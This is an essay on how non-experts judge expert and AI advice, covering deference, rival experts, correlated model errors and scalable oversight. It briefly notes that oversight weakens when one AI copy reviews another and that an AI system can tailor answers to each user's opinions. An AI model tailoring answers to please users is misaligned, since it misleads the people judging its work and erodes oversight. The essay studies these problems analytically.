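# How people judge expert answers they cannot understand, and what this means for overseeing AI

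## Judging an answer one cannot follow

People get most of their beliefs about medicine, engineering or physics from someone who knows more than they do. A patient accepts a diagnosis, a chess player copies an engine's move, a biologist builds on a protein structure predicted by the AI program AlphaFold, and usually none of them could reconstruct how the answer was reached. Philosophers have asked when it is reasonable to accept such answers, and psychologists have measured how well people judge them. More recently, the question has become practical in AI safety, because people now supervise AI systems that are better than they are at some of the work being supervised.

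An accident over southern Germany shows the problem in a simple form. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other. Both carried TCAS, a computer that watches for nearby traffic and instructs pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that the Tupolev's crew received two conflicting instructions within seconds of each other. TCAS instructed them to climb, while the Swiss air traffic controller told them to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. The crew did not respond at first, but they obeyed the controller when he repeated the order fourteen seconds later. The Boeing's pilots were also descending, as their own TCAS had instructed. The aircraft collided above Überlingen, killing all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots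 of the Boeing, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case history *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

The Tupolev's crew could not go through the computer's calculation or see the controller's radar screen. They had only two conflicting instructions and less than a minute. FlightGlobal quotes the German investigators' finding that the system's design allows only one procedure after the computer gives an instruction, which is to follow it, even if the crew must then depart from what air traffic control has told them. Under such a rule, the crew doesn't have to judge which source to believe, because someone has decided that beforehand. The rule works only if crews know it and find it unambiguous, and the investigators called clear instructions on this point an essential prerequisite.

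The crew in this case was the *judge*, the party who must accept or reject an answer. The computer and the controller were *advisers*, who supplied the answers and each had information that the crew lacked. A *cue* is any observable sign from which a judge infers that an answer is right. The crew's cues included the controller's official standing, the urgency of the wording and the fact that the order came twice. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, established independently of the adviser. Here it came from radar data and flight recorders, too late to help anyone on board.

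### Following, checking and relying on a source

A judge may be able to follow the reasoning behind an answer, check the result, or point to evidence that the source is reliable. Any of these can occur alone, though people conflate them when they speak of "trusting" or "understanding" an answer. Someone who reads an anonymous argument that house prices will fall next year may follow every step without being able to test the forecast or knowing who wrote it. Someone who finds a number on a scrap of paper and opens a safe with it has checked the result without knowing who wrote the number or how they got it. Grundmann's *Experts* describes Max, who has only evidence about the source. He knows no advanced mathematics, but he asks a friend who is a world-famous mathematician, and his mathematical beliefs are almost always true.

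The safe is an example of a *checkable* answer, one that a reliable test can show to be correct even if nobody understands why it is. Few checks are as good as that one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who must verify a language model's claims without seeing the model's workings. It states its guarantees in terms of how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Both error rates are close to zero for a safe, but neither is for a long contract or a thousand lines of computer code.

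Sometimes the adviser has no reasoning to offer either. Grundmann gives the example of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920), who found correct solutions to many difficult problems without having proofs of them. Other people still had good grounds to defer to him because he was so reliable, and Grundmann concludes that an expert need not understand why the answers are right. But evidence that a source is reliable usually traces back to someone who checked its answers. In Ramanujan's case, that required mathematicians who could prove or test some of his results.

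### Why dependence on experts is normal

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that even careful people cannot avoid relying on sources. Suppose person A has evidence for a proposition, *p*. Person B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*; B knows, for instance, that A has spent years on the relevant research. Suppose also that B has not done the research, could not do it, cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig thinks we have to call B's belief in *p* rational even then, because otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and individuals would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew.

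B could read up on the subject and think independently, which may work on a single question. Hardwig argues that, as a general policy, this would leave B with crude and untested beliefs about nearly everything, since there is far more relevant evidence than one person can master. B can sensibly ask other experts whether A is any good, but B is then relying on those experts rather than thinking independently.

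Scientists are in the same position with each other. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reported how often a beam of photons produces a certain kind of short-lived particle. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists spent roughly another 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then measured 300,000 events to isolate 47. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper, and since all of them were experimentalists, none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Hardwig leaves open whether a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or whether only the community as a whole can know it.

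Critics have objected to the claim that B's reasons are not evidence for *p* at all. Hardwig defends it by observing that the case for *p* is no stronger after B learns about A's research than it was before. That is true of all the evidence anyone has, which already included A's, but it does not seem true of B's own evidence. If people with A's training usually get such questions right, then hearing A assert *p* ought to make B more confident of *p*. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects the no-evidence claim because one can keep Hardwig's picture of experts who depend on one another while avoiding the paradoxes.

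In *Experts*, a paper mainly about how a novice can choose between rival experts, Goldman (2001) objects that Hardwig makes lay trust sound blind when it need not be. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with their eyes closed while a voice nearby describes the make and colour of each passing vehicle. The listener can reasonably believe the voice until they look up and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The listener has learned nothing new about the traffic, but no longer has a reason to believe the descriptions. So evidence about a source can be strong or weak, and some people will use it better than others, which an experiment can measure.

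### Accepting more answers, and accepting the right ones

The measure is *discernment*: how much more often a judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. In symbols,

discernment = P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong).

Suppose an adviser gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. One judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. That makes 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 80% of the accepted answers are right, the same share as if the judge had accepted everything. The judge's discernment, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is zero, and the judge has rejected eight right answers to catch two wrong ones. A second judge also accepts 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. This judge accepts 78 answers, of which 72, or 92%, are right, and has a discernment of 60 percentage points.

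The odds that an accepted answer is right are the odds before anyone judged, here 4 to 1, multiplied by the ratio of the acceptance rate for right answers to the rate for wrong ones. For the second judge that ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 12 to 1. A very suspicious judge who accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones reaches the same odds but rejects 56 right answers. Discernment reflects this loss because it is the difference between the two rates, not their ratio, and for this judge it is only 20 points.

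An experiment that measures only final decisions can miss all of this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to decide whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI model that was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only the advice. Others also saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, with a short explanation of each. Participants with the fullest display followed correct advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who saw only the advice. Their own decisions were also right more often (66.9% compared with 61.8%).

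Decisions improved because people agreed more often with an adviser that was usually right. They also accepted wrong advice more often, 64.6% of the time with the fullest display compared with 56.2% with the barest. Discernment hardly changed, at about 12 points with the barest display and 13 with the fullest. If people had agreed every time, they would have scored 75%, better than any group in the study.

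Some of the extra agreement with the model came from a cue that Mishra and colleagues had deliberately made uninformative. Participants followed the advice more when they could see that the photographs and the specifications led the model to the same verdict, but seeing that the two conflicted made no difference. The experimenters had chosen the cars so that the model was right equally often in both situations. Outside the laboratory, agreement between two partly independent assessments is normally some evidence that they are right, so the participants were applying a sensible rule where it did not hold.

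The term "appropriate reliance" is used in different senses, which makes it easier to confuse agreement with discernment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust in and reliance on AI, defines it as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect and to act on the difference, which is close to discernment. Mishra and colleagues use it for the share of final decisions that are correct, and then break that share down. A reader who looked only at the overall share would mistake a rise in agreement with the AI for a rise in skill.

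Suspicion can likewise look like skill at spotting falsehoods. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites survey experiments in which fact-checks and media literacy lessons lowered belief in true reports as well as false ones. Misinformation researchers have therefore adopted signal detection analysis, a statistical method that estimates a person's ability to tell true from false separately from their general readiness to believe.

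Surveys of trust cannot distinguish people who trust a good adviser from people who trust a bad one. They measure how much people trust an adviser, which tends to rise with how much of its advice they accept. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who reported more trust in the system followed its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). Ratings can still reflect an adviser's quality. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got no feedback did not adjust their reliance to the quality of the assistant, but they correctly estimated that the helpful assistant had made fewer false statements. The experimenters could check those estimates because they knew how good each assistant was, whereas an ordinary trust survey includes no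 such measure of quality to compare the answers with.

A judge can also show good discernment by luck. They might accept the right answers in one batch because those answers happened to be longer, then do badly on the next batch. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that scoring people on whether they accept right advice and reject wrong advice shows that their reliance matched the facts, but not what it was based on. Trust is *warranted* when it is based on evidence that actually makes the answer likely to be right. By that standard, distrust can be reasonable too. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends users who decline to defer to an AI system that has not demonstrated its reliability.

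### When the adviser is an AI system

AI researchers use *scalable oversight* to mean methods for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The supervisor can be a person, but *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also allows other weak evaluators, such as a smaller model.

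Lack of time can put even an expert in the novice's position. An engineer who could follow a piece of code in a week, but doesn't have the week, must judge it by cues. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human overseers long before its difficulty does. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more. They say they know of no documented case in which a leading lab uses a scalable oversight protocol in production.

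Research on how novices judge experts matters for training AI systems as well as for using them. Developers train many AI systems on human judgments of which answers are better, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) warns that a system trained this way might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. If judges reliably fall for a certain kind of wrong answer, training will reward it. The paper therefore proposes experiments without AI, in which two human experts, one of them lying, debate a question they know the answer to in front of a layperson. In an informal trial on a question in theoretical computer science, the layperson picked the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest expert did not notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it.

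Bowman and colleagues describe a related design, called sandwiching because the AI model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts work with the model, which they have reason to doubt, and may not get help from the experts. The experts only mark the results at the end. The non-experts stand in for the people who will one day oversee systems more capable than any expert, when nobody will be able to mark the results.

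Unlike AI systems, human experts belong to professions, and this difference affects anything one might carry over to AI from research on human experts. Rivals gain by exposing an expert's mistakes, a reputation takes years to build, and courts or licensing boards can penalize negligence. A patient who knows no medicine therefore benefits from other doctors' scrutiny. Hardwig relied on such scrutiny when he wrote that a layperson has reason to worry about an expert's bias or bad faith, but that this matters less among peers because biased colleagues "will be found out".

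AI companies also face competition and possible lawsuits, so some of this pressure applies to them. But the model itself has no licence to lose, and the peer that reads its work is often another copy of it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, writing under the pseudonym roon, who said that staff have no choice but to ask a second copy of Astra, the company's model, to read what the first produced. Because both copies came from the same training, the second is likely to miss some of the first one's errors.

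## What a novice can learn about rival experts

If an engineer tells a town council that a bridge is safe, the councillors can reasonably believe it without knowing any engineering. If a second engineer says that the bridge is about to fail, they cannot believe both, and trusting engineers in general does not help them choose. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. A novice here is someone who has no opinions about the subject, or lacks the confidence to set their own opinions against an expert's, and who cannot become an expert before having to decide. Socrates raises an early version of the problem in Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, when he asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

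Jurors have a similar problem when two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The jurors did not see the crime, but they can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice can make comparable checks on people who claim to be experts rather than eyewitnesses.

### Esoteric and exoteric statements

Novices can assess some of what an expert says. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to the expert's field and the novice cannot tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if the novice can. Some statements are esoteric because they use technical vocabulary, but statements in plain words can be esoteric too. Everyone understands the claim that a bridge will stand for another ten years, but few can assess it.

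The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether it was true, but on that day anyone there will be able to.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence about rival experts: the arguments they exchange, the number of other experts on each side, other experts' appraisals of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. This section covers the number of experts last because it involves some mathematics.

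A novice cannot check most of the premises in an expert's *arguments*, and is also badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert has a reply to every piece of evidence the other brings up, and the other never manages a reply, the novice can infer that the first expert probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right, even without being able to tell whether the replies are correct. Goldman treats speed and fluency as much weaker signs, since well-coached witnesses have them too.

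Even the weight Goldman gives to replies is probably too much. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled at debating. Grundmann points out that a novice can count replies, but a quack may produce as many as an expert. Counting only the good replies would separate the two, but only an expert could tell which replies are good.

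*Appraisals* by other experts include degrees, professional accreditation and prizes. Goldman regards them as a form of agreement, because experts award a qualification to candidates who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that those experts consider basic. A diploma in astrology shows only that other astrologers approve of its holder, unless the novice has some reason to trust astrologers.

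A novice can often find out about experts' *interests* more easily than about anything else. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to discover, because the other experts a novice might consult have it too.

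Goldman thinks that *track records* may be the best evidence, because novices can sometimes check later what only experts could judge at first. People who know nothing about air conditioning can see whether the machine runs again after a repair. Success is stronger evidence when a lucky guess is unlikely, as when a doctor picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands. Once novices have verified a few experts, they can extend some trust to the people those experts trained or recommend. But a juror cannot look up a witness's past answers, and some successes prove less than they seem to. Levy observes that if new brake pads work well, this shows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

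### How much agreement is worth

Counting the experts on each side seems simpler than any of this. To see what the count is worth, let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y stand for the events that expert X and expert Y endorse it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

odds on H after both endorsements = prior odds × [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

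Each fraction in square brackets is a *likelihood ratio*. It compares how probable an endorsement is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. In the last fraction, both probabilities are for the case where X has already endorsed the claim.

Suppose H is as likely to be true as false, so the prior odds are 1 to 1, and each expert is right 80% of the time whether H is true or false. X's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 1 and the probability of H to 80%. If Y reached the same view independently, Y's endorsement multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. But if Y copies X, Y was certain to endorse H once X had, whether or not H is true. Y's endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 80%.

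Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. The same holds when the copying is inconsistent. If Y agrees with X 40% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is 0.4/0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a Y a *non-discriminating reflector* of X. Under the general rule, which critics call the non-independence principle, a novice who knows that some opinions are totally non-independent of each other should count only one of them.

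Y's endorsement adds evidence when Y is more likely to agree with X's true claims than with X's false ones. This can happen if Y ran a separate experiment or checked X's reasoning for flaws. Partial independence is enough. If Y copies X half the time and works independently the other half, Y agrees with 90% of X's true claims and 60% of the false ones. Y's agreement is then 1.5 times as likely when X is right, so it raises the odds that X is right from 4:1 to 6:1, and the probability from 80% to 86%.

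The same arithmetic shows how a minority can outweigh a majority. Suppose three independent experts endorse H, while a guru and nine followers reject it, and all of them are right 80% of the time. The three supporters multiply the odds of H by 64, and the ten opponents divide them by only 4, which leaves odds of 16 to 1 in favor of H. Goldman makes the same point about creationists, who would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

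Agreement among experts may add no evidence if they all use the same method, even if they have never met. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines that one person, Dawn, tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people use the chickens' strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says that a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should think the two equally likely, because one method has failed and there is no reason to suspect either more. The millions count as one opinion, even if each discovered the method alone, because anyone who heard one of their verdicts could have predicted the rest.

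Barnett therefore asks how predictable the agreement was beforehand, not whether anyone copied. Agreement that is predictable only because both experts are good keeps its value, but agreement is worth less when the experts tend to make the same mistakes. Barnett also describes the opposite case, in which two people are each right five times out of six but have such different strengths that they never make the same mistake. When they agree, they are certainly right, whereas two independent experts of the same quality would be right 96% of the time when they agreed.

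### Followers who choose whom to follow

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that the non-independence principle is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the dispute by Alves and Posselt, illustrates the objection with weather forecasts. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may be bad at forecasting but good at judging meteorologists. If several sensible people rely on the same meteorologist, a newcomer to the town learns something about that meteorologist, and so has more reason to believe the forecast.

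Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a novice thinks X is equally likely to be a real expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a charlatan, who is right half the time. If the novice first thought H as likely to be true as false, X's endorsement makes it 70% likely. Now Y, who knows nothing about the subject but can always recognize a charlatan, decides to follow X. That decision shows that X is a real expert, so H becomes 90% likely, even though Y has looked at no evidence for H.

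So Coady is right that a follower's opinion can count, but the formula already allows for this. X's true claims are more likely than X's false ones to have come from a real expert, so Y is more likely to go along with the true ones. The last ratio is about 3.9 in this example, so Y is not what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector. The example shows that not all followers are like the guru's.

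Barnett gives the example of a student, Chad, who checks whether his classmate Beth is generally good at logic and then copies her exam answer. Chad's matching answer suggests that Beth passed his check, but it adds nothing for an observer who already knows that she passed. So when ten people choose the same expert after reading the same favourable review, their choices add very little to the review.

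### Anderson's criteria for laypeople

Goldman offers no procedure for weighing the five sources against each other and does not test them on a real dispute. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, tries to make such criteria usable by anyone with a high-school education and access to the web. She argues that voters need to be able to judge whom to believe because they have to decide on policies that depend on science they cannot assess.

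Anderson proposes that novices assess a scientist's expertise, honesty and responsibility. Her eight-step ladder of expertise goes from laypeople through science graduates and people with doctorates in other fields to active researchers and leaders in the field in question. The weight of someone's testimony increases most steeply on the top three steps, where people publish research in the field. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, earlier fraud and misleading use of statistics. Scientists are irresponsible, in Anderson's sense, if they avoid peer review or keep repeating a publicly refuted claim without answering the refutation.

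That last sign is a more modest version of Goldman's evidence from arguments. Anderson imagines someone who denies evolution and says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier just repeats the claim. A novice who knows nothing about fossils can see that this is not a reply. However, a novice can only use this test to identify people who argue badly. A denier who falsely replied that two of the animals were reptiles would have passed.

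Anderson then tells novices to look for a consensus among the remaining experts, using surveys of the literature, surveys of the experts and statements by bodies such as national academies. Anderson advises them to suspend judgment until a consensus exists, and then to accept it even if a few scientists dissent.

To show that this is feasible, Anderson applied the criteria to climate change, using only the first few results of a simple Google search and their prominent links. Wikipedia led her to a survey in which 97% of climatologists actively publishing on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. It also led her to a petition with 31,072 signatures against this view. Only 1,400 signers claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher.

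Anderson already knew a good deal about the controversy when she made this search. Her search shows that the information was easy to find, but not that most novices would look for it or interpret it as she did. She similarly distinguishes between being able to judge experts and being inclined to. In the polls she cites, the share of Americans who thought that human activity had caused global warming fell from 61% in 2007 to 50% in 2010, while scientists became more confident of it.

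### Novices who start with the wrong opinion

The philosopher Johnny Brennan argues that the criteria are much harder to use than Anderson suggests, especially for novices whose opinions are already wrong. These novices need the criteria most but are the least likely to use them correctly, because they lack the background knowledge and their biases make them resist correction. One of Brennan's examples, which Levy takes up, is William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Brennan counts Happer as an outsider to climate science and asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy thinks this is even harder to judge than Brennan suggests, because climate science draws on physics, so being a physicist does not settle whether someone is an outsider.

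Anderson's own sources support Brennan on bias. She reports experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people were much more likely to recognize a highly qualified author as an expert if the author's conclusion fit their values. Someone with this bias can go through Anderson's whole list in good faith and end up more convinced of their original opinion.

Brennan has found a fault in how people use the criteria, but the best reply is that a criterion can be informative even if many people misapply it. Some of Anderson's criteria also leave much less room for bias than others. Whether any national science academy rejects a claim is a yes-or-no question, whereas deciding whether a scientist has misused statistics takes judgment. As a partial remedy, Brennan proposes that novices assess themselves as they assess experts, for instance by asking whether they would find the same qualifications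 convincing in someone on the other side. Brennan is only cautiously optimistic about this remedy, which relies on biased people being willing to look for their own bias.

Most people do not need to learn the criteria from scratch. In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) criticize Goldman for assuming that novices are competent and unbiased, but they also find that his list largely matches the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's review of research on how people assess what others tell them. People already consider a source's past performance, its incentives and how many others agree. But they also check a message against what they already believe, and Mercier argues that people who are too tired to assess it properly become more stubborn, not more gullible. This stubbornness protects people whose opinions were already right, but makes it harder to correct people whose opinions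 were wrong.

### Whether the criteria themselves take expertise

Levy's objection applies even to careful and unbiased novices. People who dispute a scientific consensus often admit that most scientists disagree with them, but blame groupthink. To answer them, a novice would have to know whether the scientists' opinions are independent enough. But scientists in a healthy field also rely on each other constantly. A biologist may accept evolutionary theory partly on trust, and drop a hypothesis that conflicts with it. The appropriate amount of dependence varies between fields, and Levy argues that only someone who knows the field can tell when there is too much.

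He finds the same difficulty with the other criteria. Industry money may bias a scientist, but academic scientists also need grants and want prestige, so a novice has to judge which incentives do more damage. Both sides of a long dispute usually include people with excellent credentials. Levy compares novices who try to settle such matters to experts who make claims outside their own fields, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. If trained scientists are unreliable outside their fields, he sees no reason to expect novices to do better.

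Levy accepts that people use Goldman's criteria and can gain knowledge by doing so. But he thinks the criteria only extend trust that people already have, for example from a university to its graduates or from a journal to the claims it publishes. People who trust the wrong institutions extend their trust just as conscientiously and arrive at false beliefs. On this view, no list of criteria can show novices whether they trust the right institutions.

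This seems correct for disputes like the one over climate change, in which one side has worked hard to look like the other, but it is less convincing as a general claim. Levy says that disputes tend not to last when a track record is easy to read. The disputes that last are therefore mostly those the criteria have failed to settle, and they make the criteria look worse than they are.

Track records also give novices an initial reason to trust experts. Someone who sees an eclipse occur on the predicted day has evidence about astronomers that does not depend on already trusting a university. Trusting the same astronomers about the age of the universe is an extension, as Levy would say, but it extends something the novice has checked. A novice can also learn from a consensus without first refuting every charge of groupthink. In the earlier example, an expert who copied half the time still raised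 the probability from 80% to 86%.

Levy concludes that it would be better to change the environment than to instruct novices. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, trade associations and government rules partly replaced personal reputation, and he wants an equivalent for information. The rule that pilots must follow their collision-avoidance computer is an arrangement of this kind.

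### When AI systems agree

Anyone who doubts an AI system's answer can ask several other systems the same question within a minute. If they all agree, this looks like an expert consensus. But developers train many language models on overlapping text, so the models may resemble Barnett's chicken-sexers. The models may all have learned an error that is common in that text, even though none of them copies another's answer.

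In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues measured how often more than 350 models made the same errors. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different developers and architectures. Newer models have since replaced many of those in the study, so the figure may have changed.

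A simplified calculation shows how shared errors weaken a consensus as evidence. Suppose that each of ten models is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. On half the questions they all give the same answer because they learned it from the same sources, and on the other half their errors are independent. The user cannot tell which kind a question is. Suppose also that a claim is initially as likely to be true as false. If the user asks two of the models and both endorse the claim, it is 86% likely to be true. If the user asks all ten and they all endorse it, the probability is only 82%. Ten independent models would all be right only about 11% of the time, so when all ten agree, they probably share a source on that question, and their answers are little more evidence than one model's answer. If the ten had been fully independent, their agreement would have made the odds about a million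 to one in favor of the claim.

So the user needs to know how often the models make the same mistakes, as well as how many of them agree and how accurate each one is. The overall rate of agreement does not show this, because two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of yes-or-no questions even if they never make the same mistake. It is more informative to take the questions that one model gets wrong and count how often the other is wrong in the same way. Researchers can measure this far more easily for AI models than for human experts, because they can give every model thousands of questions with known answers. The overlap may be different on questions that nobody can yet answer, which are the ones on which people most want a second opinion.

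A second opinion is more useful if it comes from a system that tends to make different mistakes, even a somewhat less accurate one, or from a different method, such as running the code or repeating the measurement. Disagreement is useful even between models with similar training, because if two models give incompatible answers, a user who knows nothing about the subject can still tell that at least one is wrong.

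## Credentials, confidence and other signs of expertise

Philosophers have listed evidence that a novice could use to choose an expert. Researchers can find out what people actually use by asking them, or by changing one detail about an adviser and seeing whether trust changes.

### Degrees and experience

Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) used both methods in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*. They first asked 208 American adults to rate how relevant 18 attributes would be in working out who is an expert on topics such as nutrition, stock investments and abortion. Participants gave the highest ratings to personal experience, general intelligence and signs of honesty, such as moral character and financial incentives, and lower ratings to years of education, a relevant degree and awards from peers.

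In the second experiment, 498 people read six short biographies of fictional experts and rated how far they would trust each one. The researchers varied seven details independently and at random, which let them measure each detail's effect separately. Long research experience raised trust by 0.54 standard deviations, a relevant degree by 0.53 and recognition from other scientists by 0.41. Some personal experience of the topic added only 0.16, an Ivy League education 0.11 and a large social media following 0.09.

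When asked, people had put personal experience above degrees, but a relevant degree changed their trust more than three times as much as personal experience did. The comparison is a little unfair, because the biographies mentioned only an anecdote or so of personal experience, while the questionnaire let people imagine any amount. Still, most philosophers of expertise would recommend the cues that had the largest effects. The experiment cannot show how well those cues help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because its fictional experts had no right or wrong answers to accept.

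People also apply these cues to an expert's critics. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports three Australian experiments, each with 105 to 110 participants, in which people read about a scientific claim and then about someone who disputed it. They trusted the original scientist more when the critic had no expertise in the subject.

One detail about an expert changed people's impressions of the expert's other qualifications. Readers who saw that an expert had a relevant degree also thought the expert had studied the topic for longer and attended a more prestigious institution, regardless of what they had read about either. This kind of guess is often reasonable about human experts. It is hard to get a medical degree without spending years with patients, and someone who knows how to treat one heart condition usually knows about others.

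An AI model can pass a medical exam without the experience that people who pass it normally have. Its score is good evidence of how it will answer similar questions, but weaker evidence of how well it will do the rest of a doctor's work, such as noticing that a patient has left something out. A person who reads "passed the medical licensing exam" and pictures a doctor is making the same inference as the readers of the biographies, but the model may lack a doctor's other abilities.

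### Choosing the adviser who agrees

The third experiment by Güngör and colleagues added the expert's opinions. They gave 1,776 people, roughly half of them pro-choice and half pro-life, a biography of someone who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The writer had either a medical degree and long research experience, or a degree in mechanical engineering and only three years of work on the topic. Some participants also learned which side the writer took.

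Qualifications still mattered, but the author's views explained more than twice as much of the variation in trust. On a seven-point scale, people gave an average of 5.05 to the engineer who agreed with them and 4.01 to the medical researcher who disagreed. They also thought the engineer's academic background was more relevant to abortion when the engineer agreed with them. The researchers found no difference between the two camps in the strength of this bias. In the first experiment, people had not rated an expert's politics as especially relevant, so either they didn't know how much politics influenced them or they didn't want to admit it.

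Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, found that people turned to others who shared their political views for help with a task unrelated to politics, even when other people were more accurate at it.

It can be sensible to trust people who agree with you. Suppose a judge is right on a share *a* of yes-or-no questions, and an adviser who makes independent mistakes is right on a share *r*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

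P(agree) = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*).

The chance that the judge and adviser agree rises with the adviser's accuracy, *r*, only if the judge's own accuracy, *a*, is above one half. A judge who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90%-accurate adviser on 74% of questions and with a 60%-accurate one on 56%, so more frequent agreement indicates the better adviser. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, the figures are 42% and 48%, and more frequent agreement indicates the worse one.

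Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023), in *‘Identify the Expert’*, tested what people do when they are in the second position without realizing it. They recruited 600 people, representative of England and Wales in age and sex, to answer ten two-option economics questions. After each question, participants saw the answers of two computerized advisers. The Expert always gave the answer that academic economists agreed on. The Populist gave the most popular answer among 120 members of the public in a pilot study, which was right on only four of the ten questions. Participants knew how each adviser worked, but not which was which. They then chose one to answer the questions for them, and earned £3.15 if they picked the Expert and £1.05 if they picked the Populist.

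Only 32.5% of participants picked the Expert, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Excluding ties, about 85% picked the adviser who had agreed with them more often. Many drew a reasonable conclusion from the false premise that their own answers were good. On one question, participants' average confidence was above 80%, although fewer than 30% answered correctly. When the researchers applied Bayes' rule using each participant's own confidence, the result favored the Expert in 28.5% of cases, even less often than the participants had.

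Two other versions of the experiment removed this excuse. In one, participants also learned how many questions they had answered correctly. The Expert was always right, so someone with five right answers could be sure that the Expert had agreed with them exactly five times. If the Populist had agreed with them seven times, they could tell the two apart by counting agreements. Even so, just 42% chose the Expert. In the other version, participants saw a stranger's answers and score instead of their own, so their pride was not at stake, and 34% chose the Expert.

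The Populist did so well partly because the public was wrong on most of these questions. On a subject that most people know well, the two advisers would have given nearly the same answers. But someone overseeing an AI system that knows more than they do is in much the same position as the participants. The system is most useful on questions the overseer would have got wrong, and an overseer who judges answers by whether they match their own opinion will reject the system's answers to those questions. An AI system can also tailor its answers to each user's opinions, whereas the Populist had to give everyone the same answers.

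### Specific detail

When people have no credentials to go on, they can still partly judge how much a person knows from how that person talks about a subject. In *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) had 100 people take trivia quizzes in categories such as basketball and classic rock and describe pictures from the same categories. Another 160 people then read pairs of descriptions and guessed which writer had scored better on the quiz. With a single description from each writer, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

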